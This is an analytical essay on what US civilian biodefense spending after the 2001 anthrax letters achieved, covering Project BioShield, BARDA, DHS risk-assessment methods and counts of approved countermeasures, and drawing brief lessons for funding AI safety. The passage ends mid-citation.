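# What US biodefense research spending achieved, and what it implies for funding AI safety

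## Why did the United States start paying for defenses against unlikely biological attacks?

Biodefense is the work of preventing, detecting and treating disease that someone spreads on purpose. The United States' civilian biodefense program was small at the end of the 1990s and very large by 2004. After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people, Congress provided tens of billions of dollars for laboratories, drugs, vaccines, detectors and hospital planning, much of it meant for attacks that had not happened and might never happen. That record is now long enough to examine, and it is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because a government that wants to protect against catastrophic AI failures or misuse must also spend money before anyone knows whether the disaster will come.

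### The letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators in Washington and to media offices in New York and Florida. Anthrax is a bacterial disease, most dangerous when a person breathes in the spores. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) counts 22 people who caught it, 11 by inhaling spores and 11 through the skin. Five of those who inhaled spores died. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one large mail center in Washington stayed closed for more than two years.

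The anthrax letters killed five people, which would not normally be enough to redirect a national budget. But they came weeks after the attacks of September 11, and senior officials suspected that the two attacks were connected. Vice President Dick Cheney called it "reasonable" to assume a link, and three days later President George W. Bush spoke of a possible connection to Osama bin Laden (Kim 2022, *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*). As far as anyone can now tell, they were wrong. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's own infectious disease institute, had sent the letters alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment, so no jury weighed the evidence. Congress had written its biodefense laws long before then, with terrorists and weapons of mass destruction in mind.

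The medical response in 2001 also went badly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first recommended two antibiotics and then settled on one; it prescribed 60 days of pills and then extended the course by 40 days. Kim argues that this confusion explains why later policy concentrated on getting drugs and vaccines to large numbers of people quickly after an attack. Efforts to prevent attacks received less than 2 percent of federal money related to bioweapons, according to a tally of 2001 to 2008 budgets by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group.

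Kim borrows from the biodefense scholar Richard Danzig the idea that this field moves by "punctuated evolution", in which little changes until a shock forces decision-makers to act. The dates fit fairly well. Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act in June 2002, eight months after the anthrax letters. It passed a broader preparedness law in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, and revised that law in 2013, after the 2009 influenza pandemic. But Congress had started a national stockpile of medicines in 1999 without a shock on that scale. The stockpile began with $51 million (Elbe 2014, *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*), which may indicate how much money foresight alone could raise.

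### A product with one buyer

Fear explains why Congress was willing to spend, but not why the government had to organize the making of drugs and vaccines, which in most of medicine it leaves to companies. *The Project BioShield Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) reports the industry's explanation that the diseases involved occur so rarely that companies saw little reason to invest the hundreds of millions of dollars a new treatment requires. The drug companies' trade association made this argument to Congress in 2003, and although its members stood to gain from the remedy, the reasoning is sound. A blood pressure drug has patients every year, but smallpox no longer exists in nature, so the only large customer for a smallpox drug is a government that wants a stockpile. A company cannot know in advance whether the government will buy the drug, or at what price. Once the company has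 spent its money on development, a lone buyer can also bargain the price down close to the cost of manufacture, and a company that foresees this may never begin.

The payment a company needs to justify developing a vaccine rises quickly when the vaccine might fail or find no buyer. Suppose, hypothetically, that a vaccine costs $300 million to develop and has a one-in-four chance of working. Ignoring the years of waiting for revenue, the company breaks even on average only if a working vaccine earns $1.2 billion above manufacturing cost. If the company also sees only a 50% chance that the government will buy it, that figure doubles to $2.4 billion. In general, the break-even payment is the development cost divided by the chance of technical success, then divided again by the chance of a sale.

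A government can improve that sum in two ways. Push funding pays for research whether or not it succeeds, so the company risks less of its own money. A university laboratory with a federal grant to study how anthrax toxin enters cells, for instance, keeps the money even if its idea fails. Pull funding promises payment for results that meet criteria set in advance, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank that favors its wider use. In 2011, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed to pay SIGA Technologies $433 million for 1.7 million doses of a smallpox antiviral. The law required HHS to withhold at least half of such a contract's value until delivery.

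With push funding, officials must guess which teams will succeed, and taxpayers bear the losses when teams fail. Pull funding leaves those guesses and most of the losses to companies, but it works only if companies believe the money will still be there when they finish, perhaps eight years and several budget fights later.

In October 2003, Congress put $5.593 billion into a reserve for buying medical countermeasures, the official term for drugs, vaccines, diagnostic tests and devices against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. The money was an advance appropriation, which Congress sets aside for use in later years, so the program did not depend on each annual budget. HHS could commit up to $3.418 billion of it in fiscal years 2004 to 2008 and the rest by the end of fiscal 2013. (A federal fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year.) According to the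 Congressional Research Service's legislative history, *Project BioShield*, the Bush administration had asked for a permanent appropriation with no ceiling, to be spent at the president's discretion. Congress instead chose a fixed sum and a fixed term, and it kept the power to take money back, which it later used.

### From the laboratory to the stockpile

Several agencies have a part in turning an idea for, say, an anthrax drug into boxes on a shelf.

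Early-stage research is mainly the responsibility of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In February 2002 NIAID began convening panels of scientists to draw up a research plan. The resulting agenda sorted dangerous organisms into tiers, with those that cause smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague in the top one. NIAID pays for basic biology, the search for candidate products and some clinical research. Its budget request for fiscal 2003 gave an example of the kind of finding it wanted more of. Scientists it funded had identified the protein on human cells to which anthrax toxin attaches, and had shown in the laboratory that a soluble copy of that protein could bind the toxin before it did harm. NIAID also requested many more high-containment laboratories, which are sealed facilities for handling such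 organisms.

Turning a result like that into a drug still takes safety trials, larger batches and a factory process that gives the same product every time. Since 2006 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office of HHS, has paid companies for this late-stage development. Its contracts specify the tasks and may run for several years, and it typically uses them for candidates that are not yet mature enough for the government to buy. Most of this is push funding, paid to companies instead of universities.

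Project BioShield, which President Bush signed into law on July 21, 2004, lets HHS contract to buy a product that is still years from completion (up to eight years under the original law, ten since 2013) and fix the quantity and price. The Department of Homeland Security must have formally found that the agent threatens the US population enough to affect national security, which is called a material threat determination. The health secretary must also judge the evidence good enough to expect regulatory approval within the same eight or ten years. The Congressional Research Service's earlier report, *Project BioShield* (2011), explains that a company at first received nothing until it had delivered a substantial part of the order. The 2006 preparedness law, which also created BARDA and put it in charge of BioShield contracts, allowed payments of up to half the total for reaching milestones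 before delivery.

The goods go to the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines and supplies for emergencies. It grew out of the 1999 stockpile. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 gave it a firmer legal basis, and it took its present name in 2003. According to Elbe, its contents were worth $3.5 billion by 2008. The stockpile also has an annual budget, separate from BioShield, for buying products and replacing those that expire.

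The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally must approve a product as safe and effective before a company can sell it. Under BioShield, the government can buy a product before approval, so the stockpile has held unapproved drugs and vaccines. The contracts require companies to keep seeking approval after the sale. The 2004 law also created the emergency use authorization, which lets the government temporarily release an unapproved product. The health secretary must first find that the agent can cause serious or life-threatening disease, that the product may reasonably be expected to work, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

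An interagency group called the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) coordinates this work. It published its first plan for these threats in 2007. A senior HHS official chairs the group, and its members come from the FDA, the CDC, NIH and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Agriculture and Veterans Affairs.

Congress funded research from 2002 and provided a guaranteed buyer for finished products in 2004. It gave late development, the stage in between, its own agency only in 2006, the year the first large BioShield contract, for a new anthrax vaccine, collapsed.

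### How much money, and for what

NIAID's budget shows the change most sharply. *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), NIAID's reply to more than 750 microbiologists who had objected to the new priorities, puts the institute's biodefense spending at $42 million in fiscal 2001, $187 million in 2002, $1,162 million in 2003 and $1,600 million in 2004. The 2003 figure excludes another $371 million for buildings. Biodefense went from 2 percent of the institute's budget to 39 percent in three years. By NIAID's account, the administration had already decided to give the money to some agency, and the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security were candidates along with NIH.

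Some of the jump in biodefense spending came from relabeling existing research. NIAID acknowledged that before 2003 its general microbiology budget had supported much of the work on organisms such as anthrax and plague, and that this work then moved to the biodefense budget. The biodefense money also covered more than potential weapons. NIAID's list included over 50 organisms, among them influenza, salmonella and drug-resistant tuberculosis.

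Every larger total is blurred in the same way. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) gives the fullest series, based on a line-by-line review of agency budgets. The table lists three of its figures alongside the BioShield reserve.

| Amount | Fiscal years | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 billion | 2004–2013 | The BioShield reserve, for chemical, radiological and nuclear products as well as biological ones. HHS committed about $3.3 billion of it to purchases. |
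| $17.2 billion | 2001–2014 | NIAID research on biodefense and on naturally emerging infections |
| $13.9 billion | 2001–2014 | Civilian programs whose only purpose is biodefense, including the BioShield reserve |
| $78.8 billion | 2001–2014 | All civilian programs with a significant biodefense purpose, including the three amounts above |

The last three rows include the president's request for 2014; without it, the largest figure falls to $72.1 billion. That figure is often cited without explanation. Elbe, for example, wrongly calls it an investment in biodefense research. It includes $10.3 billion for state and local health departments, $7.0 billion for the stockpile, and grants to prepare hospitals for disasters of every kind. It also seems to count about $1.8 billion twice, because Sell and Watson include both the whole BioShield reserve and the BARDA budgets that Congress drew from it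 between 2009 and 2013. They exclude programs that serve only soldiers and money meant only for pandemic influenza.

Other estimates include different spending. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted $4.1 billion of relevant Defense Department money in 2001–2004, while Sell and Watson, who counted only money with civilian uses, found $2.4 billion in 2001–2005. No official figure can resolve the difference. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, point out that neither Congress nor the White House budget office tracks these programs as a whole. They estimated fiscal 2017 funding for health security of all kinds at $12.9 billion, of which roughly 13 percent, or about $1.7 billion, addressed bioterrorism.

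The United States spent somewhere between $13.9 billion and $78.8 billion on protecting civilians from deliberate attack. The lower figure is best read as a minimum because it omits nearly all of NIAID's research, including its work on anthrax. The higher figure is too high because it includes entire programs that would also help in a hurricane or a bad flu season. Any estimate of the return on this spending therefore needs to state which spending it counts.

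### What can be judged

It is nearly impossible to tell whether the spending made Americans safer. In 2014, the Congressional Research Service said that the gain from BioShield was hard to determine, and that lawmakers might take the absence of attacks since 2001 as a reason to stop paying for it. But the same absence would be expected if the stockpile had deterred attackers, if it had made no difference, or if the threat had been small all along.

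Narrower questions can be answered. Did the money produce drugs, vaccines and detectors that work, and how many of them would have existed without it? What did each one cost, including replacements for vaccines that expire unused? Did officials choose sensible threats to prepare for, given that they had almost no attacks to learn from? How else did the spending affect the rest of science and the number of people and laboratories handling dangerous organisms? That last question matters partly because the Justice Department traced the spores in the anthrax letters to a flask in a US Army biodefense laboratory.

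## How did officials decide which unlikely threats to fund against?

Officials used two methods. In the one that led to purchases, they assumed a severe attack and calculated how many doses it would require, without estimating how likely the attack was. In the other, they ranked biological agents by a combination of likelihood and harm, but the scientists the government asked to review this method advised against using it.

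### From a scenario to an order for doses

The BioShield law made the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responsible for the first step. For each agent, DHS asked intelligence officials to describe a plausible attack by terrorists who wanted as many casualties as possible. Analysts then estimated how many people the attack would expose, and to what dose. DHS uses this study, called a material threat assessment, to decide whether to issue the material threat determination that BioShield purchases require. *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts 17 assessments between 2004 and 2010, 14 of which led to determinations.

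HHS modelers, working through PHEMCE, then estimated from the exposures how many people would fall ill, need hospital care or die, using data on how much of an agent causes infection and how soon symptoms appear. They also varied how quickly doctors or air sensors would notice the attack and how long it would take to hand out medicine. Working groups used the results to write requirements for particular products, and HHS decided what to buy.

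The quantities needed depend heavily on the scenario. Suppose an anthrax release exposes 500,000 people and each needs two antibiotic pills a day for 60 days. Officials would need 60 million pills. If they cannot tell who breathed in spores and must treat three people for every one exposed, they would need 180 million.

DHS named its first four threats in 2004: anthrax, botulinum toxin, smallpox, and radiological and nuclear materials. GAO's *Project BioShield Act* (2009) lists nine more from 2006: the bacteria that cause plague, tularemia, typhus, glanders and melioidosis; a drug-resistant form of anthrax; and the Ebola, Marburg and Junin viruses, which cause hemorrhagic fever. By July 2009, HHS had BioShield contracts for seven products, all of them against the four threats from 2004.

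A determination means, roughly, that an attack with the agent is plausible and would be very bad. In 2011, HHS objected to GAO auditors' use of the word "risk", pointing out that a material threat assessment does not estimate the probability that anyone will use the agent. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of use next year and one with a one-in-a-million chance could therefore both qualify.

Officials had some reason to leave likelihood out, since there had been almost no attacks from which to estimate it. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress judged it more likely than not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. After the deadline passed, Mauroni pointed out in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* (2014) that no such attack had struck America. That is only weak evidence that the commission was wrong, because an event with, say,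 a 60 percent chance of happening should fail to happen four times in ten.

But starting from the worst plausible attack can lead analysts to focus on whatever is most frightening. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cited a senior intelligence official's warning that attention to technology alone can lead people to "speculate on nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality." On this view, analysts should spend more effort studying what actual adversaries intend and can do.

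The scenarios also depended on whom DHS consulted. GAO found at least four different procedures for involving other agencies across the 17 assessments, and for one assessment, DHS held no preliminary discussion with HHS and no workshop. HHS had to plan purchases around these scenarios, yet its officials said they generally had no part in the key decisions. Partly for that reason, they declined to sign an agreement with DHS in 2008. According to GAO, the two departments signed a written procedure in late 2012, eight years after the first determinations.

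### Putting probabilities on terrorists

DHS did estimate likelihood, in a separate exercise. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats, and in 2006 DHS completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a classified study of 28 agents. It used an event tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible next event with a probability attached. Engineers had already applied the technique to nuclear reactor accidents. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) describes the tree's 17 stages, which start with how often a group attempts attacks, continue through its choice of target and agent and its efforts to produce and transport the material, and end with whether anyone detects the release.

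Analysts find the probability of a scenario by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in a given year that a group attempts an attack, a 20 percent chance that it picks a certain agent, a 30 percent chance that it manages to produce it, and a 50 percent chance that nobody stops it. The scenario's probability is then 0.3 percent. If the attack would kill 50,000 people, the scenario adds 150 expected deaths a year to the agent's risk, which is the sum over all its scenarios.

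The real trees were far larger, and one agent's had 192,928 scenarios. Experts were unsure of the probabilities, so they gave ranges. For each agent, a computer drew values from those ranges 500 times and calculated the average and spread of the results. DHS then divided every result by the total for all agents, so that the 28 averages added up to 1, and ranked the agents.

DHS had asked the National Academies' National Research Council, which advised the government on science, to review the method. In 2008 the council's committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

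The committee complained partly that officials could not use the results. The final step divided each agent's expected deaths by the total, so two agents with 1,000 and 600 expected deaths a year would score 0.625 and 0.375, and so would two agents with 10 and 6. The scores rank the agents but don't show whether either one deserves a billion dollars. The committee also thought the epidemic models were more detailed than the scarce data on these diseases could support.

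The committee's deeper objection was that terrorists can look at what the United States has prepared for and choose a different attack. Event trees suit storms and equipment failures, which do not respond to defenses. The committee therefore argued that experts should not fix the probability of an attacker's choice at the start, and that the analysis should derive it from what the attacker wants and can see.

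Five committee members made the argument with an analogy to September 11. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) suggested that experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center being chosen as a target and planes as weapons. Multiplying those by the number of deaths would have made the attack look insignificant. The analogy is weaker than it seems, because multiplying small probabilities is correct if the probabilities are right, and a full event tree adds up a great many such scenarios. The more serious problem is that a fixed probability doesn't change when the defenses do. It may also miss what the attacker already knows, as *How PRA Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) argues (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes event trees). For example, a group that already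 has a working plague culture knows which agent it will use, whatever probability the analysts assign to it.

DHS (2008) rejected the committee's verdict in a long review of its draft. It said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions. DHS had polled risk experts and found that they disagreed about whether event trees were unsuitable, so it thought the call to shelve the whole assessment went too far. It also accused the committee of criticizing the wrong epidemic model, one proposed for the 2008 edition. It reported that a simpler ranking it had run in parallel confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities.

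DHS's best point was that the committee's alternatives assume an attacker who knows which choice will do the most damage. DHS noted that the US government could not always predict that itself, even after a decade of modeling.

DHS accepted most of the other recommendations and publicly promised to adopt the "credible, substantiated and actionable" ones in later editions. But Parnell and colleagues wrote that nothing in the 2008 edition would have changed the committee's assessment of the method.

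### When attackers can see the stockpile

The DHS reply does not answer the main objection, because experts estimate the probabilities before a purchase and those estimates stay the same after it, however carefully the experts thought about terrorists. A hypothetical case shows how this can affect a spending decision. Agent A has a 1 percent yearly chance of killing 100,000 people, and agent B has a 2 percent yearly chance of killing 30,000.

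| Situation | Expected yearly deaths from A | Expected yearly deaths from B | Total | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stockpile | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 | |
| Stockpile cuts A's toll by 80%; attackers do not react | 200 | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| Same stockpile; attackers drop A, and B's chance rises to 3% | 0 | 900 | 900 | 700 |
| A different product halves both tolls | 500 | 300 | 800 | 800 |

With the stockpile in place, an attack with A would kill 20,000 people, fewer than an attack with B, so an attacker who wants casualties has a reason to switch. The stockpile is still worth having in this case, but an assessment that holds attack probabilities fixed overstates its benefit by 100 lives a year. The error would be much larger if attackers could turn to a third agent, as deadly as untreated A and with no treatment, because the stockpile would then save nobody. A countermeasure's value depends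 on the attacker's next-best option, and the same will be true of defenses against the misuse of AI.

One of the committee's alternatives, described in the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), accounts for this. The government chooses its defenses, the attacker observes them and picks the attack that would do the most damage, and the government responds with whatever it has already bought. Analysts repeat the calculation for every affordable set of defenses and choose the one that leaves the least damage. The committee admitted that this method is very conservative, since it prepares for the worst attack available. Given the DHS point about what attackers can know, it seems more likely that only some attackers would switch. If half of A's would-be attackers moved to B, the stockpile in the example would save 750.

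The last row of the table, which is relevant to a later dispute, shows a product that is weaker against A but also works against B. It saves 800 a year and gives attackers no reason to switch, because A remains the deadlier choice.

### Did the assessments guide spending?

DHS spent at least $70 million on more than 20 risk assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents, according to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012). GAO found that the assessments had directly informed 2 of 12 DHS response plans. Officials said the assessments had provided background for another seven, but could not document how. Officials had not used them for the other three, and for two of those they told GAO they had not known the assessments existed.

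GAO also examined seven programs for detecting or responding to attacks and found that the assessments had directly influenced one, the BioWatch system for detecting biological agents. DHS had used them to confirm that BioWatch could generally detect the agents that posed the greatest risk. GAO recommended that DHS write rules on when to consult the assessments. DHS agreed, but in 2016 it put the rules on indefinite hold while it developed new analytical tools, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

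HHS purchases were more closely tied to the analysis. GAO's *National Preparedness* (October 2011), a second 2011 audit with the same main title as the first, found that HHS had based its 2007 priorities mainly on one type of DHS assessment and its own modeling. Between fiscal 2007 and 2010, HHS committed about $1.9 billion to developing products for those priorities and $2.4 billion to buying them. It chose which products to buy based on the agents that DHS had declared material threats, so billions of dollars in spending depended on a list made without probabilities.

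HHS had meant to revise the plan every two years, but had not done so after four. Companies also wanted to know how much HHS expected to spend on each priority before they invested their own money. HHS was still only planning to publish such estimates when GAO's *National Preparedness* audit appeared in December 2013.

### Attacks and ordinary disease

DHS compared deliberate attacks with one another. Lynn Klotz, a science fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argued in December 2007 that it should also compare them, in a single assessment, with diseases that kill people every year. In *Casting a Wider Net for Countermeasure R&D Funding Decisions*, Klotz (2008) noted that NIH spent $1.77 billion on biodefense research in fiscal 2006 and $3.1 billion on all other infectious diseases except HIV/AIDS. Those other diseases killed about 160,000 Americans a year. At the same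 spending per expected death, the biodefense budget would imply about 91,000 deaths from biological attack every year, a toll nobody expected.

Klotz acknowledged that the comparison is rough. The biodefense budget also covered some natural diseases, and an extra research dollar may achieve more against a disease that has no treatment. Klotz thought even guessed numbers were useful because they let people see which part of the argument they disagreed about.

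Gerald Epstein, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, replied in the same journal that "security entails more than public health." Biological weapons could also threaten national sovereignty and freedom of action, which governments have always paid to protect. Klotz accepted that an attack could cause economic damage and widespread fear as well as deaths, but still thought that policymakers were not responding rationally. Epstein's argument gives a reason for a government to pay more to prevent a death from attack than a death from pneumonia, but it sets no limit on how much more, so it can justify almost any budget.

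Nabi (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, an essay in the national security magazine *War on the Rocks*, arguing that natural disease now dominates biodefense. The 2022 National Biodefense Strategy treats natural, accidental and deliberate threats as one category. Nabi puts pandemic preparedness spending at about $20 billion in fiscal 2024 and says that monitoring orders for synthetic DNA receives almost nothing. He accepts that a combined strategy once made sense, but thinks AI tools have undermined it because an adversary can now design an agent to escape detection or defeat stockpiled treatments. His main evidence is a 2025 experiment in which researchers used AI to design 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. Some of the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of the variants, though updated software caught 97 percent.

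This is a good argument for separate work on prevention, such as screening orders and tracing attackers, but a weaker one for separate medicines. A vaccine protects against a virus no matter who released it, unless someone has altered the virus to resist it. Money for hospitals or vaccine factories can serve both purposes, so a combined ranking like the one Klotz proposed makes most sense there.

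### One drug for each agent

The list of named threats encouraged officials to look for a separate product for each, an approach that critics called "one bug, one drug." Manger, Pearson and colleagues (2009) reported in *Tools for Planning and Coordinating Development of Medical Countermeasures* that much of the biodefense community had come to see this as unachievable, given the cost, the time and the variety of possible agents. Ravi and Adalja (2017) estimated in *Strengthening the US Medical Countermeasure Enterprise for Biological Threats* that bringing one fully licensed countermeasure to use costs close to a billion dollars and takes a decade or more. At that price, one product for each of the 12 biological threats named by 2006 would cost about $12 billion, more than twice the BioShield reserve.

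One alternative is a broad-spectrum product, such as an antibiotic that kills many kinds of bacteria. The 2007 HHS plan already proposed these for seven of the 13 named threats. Another is a platform technology, a method of making vaccines or drugs that developers can adapt quickly to a new organism. Both could help against natural outbreaks, though judging how much they did requires looking at the record since 2014. Klotz favored broad-spectrum products because a new antibiotic would be useful in ordinary hospitals even if no attack ever came. Broad-spectrum products also leave attackers fewer gaps to exploit, as in the example above.

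Broad products cannot fully replace targeted ones. Antibiotics don't work against smallpox, which is caused by a virus, or against botulinum toxin, for which the only treatment in 2009 was an antitoxin. Relying on one broad product is also risky, because an attacker who could make a bacterium resistant to a widely stockpiled antibiotic would defeat much of the stockpile at once. DHS had put drug-resistant anthrax on its list in 2006.

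### How HHS sets priorities in 2026

HHS now considers deliberate and natural threats together, according to its preparedness office (ASPR, 2026). DHS and the intelligence agencies assess deliberate threats, while experts in human and animal health consider where a new disease might emerge. Officials combine these judgments with an estimate of each threat's potential to cause a public health emergency, and PHEMCE gives priority to the threats that pose the greatest risk to national security. PHEMCE publishes a strategy and a multiyear budget, partly so that companies can plan, and tries to balance products that work against several threats with targeted ones.

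ASPR's explanation gives no probabilities, although it describes PHEMCE's mission as preparing for "highly unlikely events." PHEMCE estimates that a well-developed set of products against every priority threat would cost $66.9 billion over five years. If funding stays at its fiscal 2026 level, Congress will fall $33.5 billion short, about half the total. The estimate comes from agencies that would spend much of the money, so it may be high. But even a much smaller gap would force officials to rank the priority threats, and outsiders would find it hard to judge that ranking without published probabilities.

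## What did the money produce?

BARDA reports its results mainly as a running total of products it supported that the FDA then approved, licensed or cleared. The total was 42 in 2018, according to ASPR, the HHS office that oversees BARDA. BARDA reported 56 in December 2020, and its website showed 101 in 2025. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) gives the latest figure, 110 in March 2026. BARDA averaged three to four approvals a year in its first 12 years and has averaged about nine a year since.

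### What the count includes

Part of that increase comes from emergency money and from work on natural disease. The total covers attack agents, pandemic influenza and newly emerging infections, as well as antibiotics for drug-resistant hospital infections. GHTC, a coalition that lobbies for global health research, credits BARDA with helping at least 45 COVID-19 products to approval or emergency authorization. Authorizations are temporary, so not all 45 are among the 110. GHTC (2026) also counts six approved products for Ebola and related viruses. GHTC's *US Agency Fact Sheet BARDA 2023* (2023) lists six tests for Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that DHS had not named as an attack threat.

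A count of approvals also gives equal weight to very different products, such as a vaccine that took 15 years to develop and a new version of a nasal swab test. The nine approvals in the year to 2018 included the first drug ever approved for smallpox, a radiation treatment and two antibiotics. Many later products are diagnostic tests, which usually need only clearance, the FDA's lighter procedure for a device that resembles one already on sale. Since 2024 the influenza program alone has supported six clearances for tests that detect several respiratory viruses at once, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). Tests can also dominate the FDA's own list of countermeasures, which includes products regardless of who paid for them. The FDA's *FY 2025 MCM Program Update* reports 25 cleared COVID-19 tests in a single year.

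ASPR names five BioShield products newly licensed since 2024. Two are antibiotics. The other three are new versions or uses of existing products: a freeze-dried smallpox vaccine, a burn treatment newly approved for children and a wound dressing newly approved for radiation injuries. These three are useful, and the freeze-dried vaccine keeps better than the original, but none protects against a threat that previously had no product.

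A running total also doesn't fall when a company stops making something, and it gives BARDA full credit for products that might have existed anyway. Companies might well have finished some of the antibiotics without federal help, but not the smallpox antiviral.

The count can also understate preparedness. It leaves out the stockpile's unapproved products and old antibiotics that work against anthrax or plague but were developed without BARDA. It also excludes methods that developers can reuse. ASPR says techniques from the Ebola program helped get candidates for two related viruses, Sudan and Marburg, into human trials.

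### What BioShield put in the stockpile

The government's purchases better indicate what it could hand out after an attack. In *Renewing the Project BioShield Act*, Kadlec (2013) counted 11 contracts worth $2.686 billion. They had bought eight products, at an average of about $336 million each, all against the four threats that DHS named in 2004. Five of the eight had FDA approval. Kadlec, a biodefense official who later ran ASPR, was arguing for renewing the program, but the figures are straightforward.

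By 2026 BioShield had supported 39 products, four short of ASPR's target for 2025. It is less clear how many of them the government obtained, because ASPR's 2026 budget request gives two figures, 27 and 34, for products delivered to the stockpile or to storage managed by the manufacturer.

Since 2025 the stockpile has been assuming responsibility for 13 BioShield products, so its annual budget must cover replacing them. The table shows what ASPR expects that to cost over five years, excluding the original purchase prices.

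| Threat | Products | Replacement cost, fiscal 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Leukine and Neulasta (help white blood cells recover), Silverlon (burn dressing) | $743 million |
| Smallpox | Jynneos (vaccine), Tpoxx (antiviral) as capsules and as an intravenous drug | $685 million |
| Anthrax | Cyfendus (vaccine), Anthim (antitoxin), Nuzyra (antibiotic) | $555 million |
| Ebola | Ervebo (vaccine), Inmazeb and Ebanga (antibody treatments) | $549 million |
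| Botulism | HBAT (antitoxin) | $277 million |

The total is $2.8 billion, slightly more than the combined value of the BioShield contracts that Kadlec counted. This understates the need, because ASPR lowered its estimates for four of the products after earlier ones far exceeded what Congress usually provides. Elsewhere in the same document, ASPR puts the cost of taking over and replacing these products at $854 million, so none of these numbers is firm. Individual products remain expensive. The Biotech Times' *Regeneron extends BARDA Inmazeb supply deal, adds $270m through 2031* (2026) reported that Regeneron, which makes Inmazeb, announced an extension of its supply contract in October 2026, worth about $270 million through 2031.

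ASPR warns that without more money the country may lose products that have no commercial market, along with what it spent to develop them. The warning is sound, because a vaccine that expires and is not replaced protects nobody, even though BARDA's count would still include it.

### Threats that still have no licensed product

Twenty years after DHS named the Marburg virus a material threat, the FDA has licensed no vaccine or treatment for it. Marburg and the Ebola viruses belong to one family, the filoviruses, and every licensed filovirus product works only against Ebola Zaire. The Sudan and Bundibugyo viruses, which also cause Ebola disease, have no licensed vaccine or treatment. BARDA is backing two vaccine candidates for Marburg and two for Sudan.

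Junin virus was on the DHS list in 2006 but no longer seems to get attention. ASPR's 2026 list of biological threats with determinations does not include it, and the products ASPR describes for that virus family are all for Lassa fever, which is caused by a related virus.

The gap is narrower for the bacterial threats. Doctors would treat plague, tularemia or melioidosis with antibiotics already on the market, and BARDA is paying for better ones, partly in case an attacker uses a resistant strain. The stockpile has an antitoxin for botulism, but NIH and BARDA are still looking for a drug that can reverse paralysis.

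### What a better measure would look like

Manger and colleagues complained in 2009 that the metrics for success in this field were "often unclear." One reason is that a response needs more than a product. Kadlec pointed out in *Case Studies of HHS Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Medical Countermeasure Development* (2010) that the risk of failure continues after a drug enters the stockpile, because someone must still get it to patients in time.

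Suppose an anthrax treatment saves 90 percent of the people who receive it promptly, the stockpile holds enough for 60 percent of those exposed, and health departments can reach 70 percent of that group in time. The treatment would then save about 38 percent of the people who would otherwise die. A second licensed treatment that saves 95 percent would add one to BARDA's count and raise that figure to 40 percent. Doubling the speed of distribution might raise it far more without adding to the count.

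ASPR does publish a few of these more useful figures. It says that more than 90 percent of Americans live within an hour of a container of nerve agent antidotes, and that US factories could produce 660 million doses of pandemic influenza vaccine within six months, roughly two for every resident. Congress would learn more from a similar figure for anthrax, such as how many exposed people the stockpile could treat within two days, than from the number of approvals. Attackers would also find it useful, which may be a reason to keep some of these figures secret.

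### The pipeline after five years

Whether the program did well for the money depends on how many products one should have expected, as well as how many it produced. Outside researchers started working on this question early.

Trull, du Laney and Dibner (2007), in *Turning biodefense dollars into products*, searched company databases and government records for products against organisms on the CDC's list of possible bioterrorism agents. They found 152 vaccines in development, of which 102 had not yet reached human trials, 35 were in phase 1 (small trials, mainly of safety), 12 were in phase 2 (larger trials that also look for benefit) and three were in phase 3 (the largest trials before approval). Of 155 treatments, 129 had not reached human trials, 16 had, and companies had recently launched the other ten. They concluded that very few products were reaching trials.

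Even those numbers make the program look more successful than it was, because the CDC's list also included common causes of food poisoning and mosquito-borne disease. Trull and colleagues named 20 products in phase 2 or beyond, but only five were for agents that DHS had declared material threats: three smallpox vaccines, one anthrax vaccine and one plague vaccine.

But five years is a short time in drug development. Matheny's 2013 doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Pharmaceutical Development*, cites average lengths of 2.4, 3.4 and 3.2 years for the three phases of human trials, so a typical candidate that entered trials at the start of 2002 would have finished around the start of 2011. The money for late development also came slowly. Congress had authorized $1 billion for BARDA through 2009 but had appropriated only $201 million by the end of 2008, according to Laser Focus World's *Opportunity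 in the still-formative biodefense plan*.

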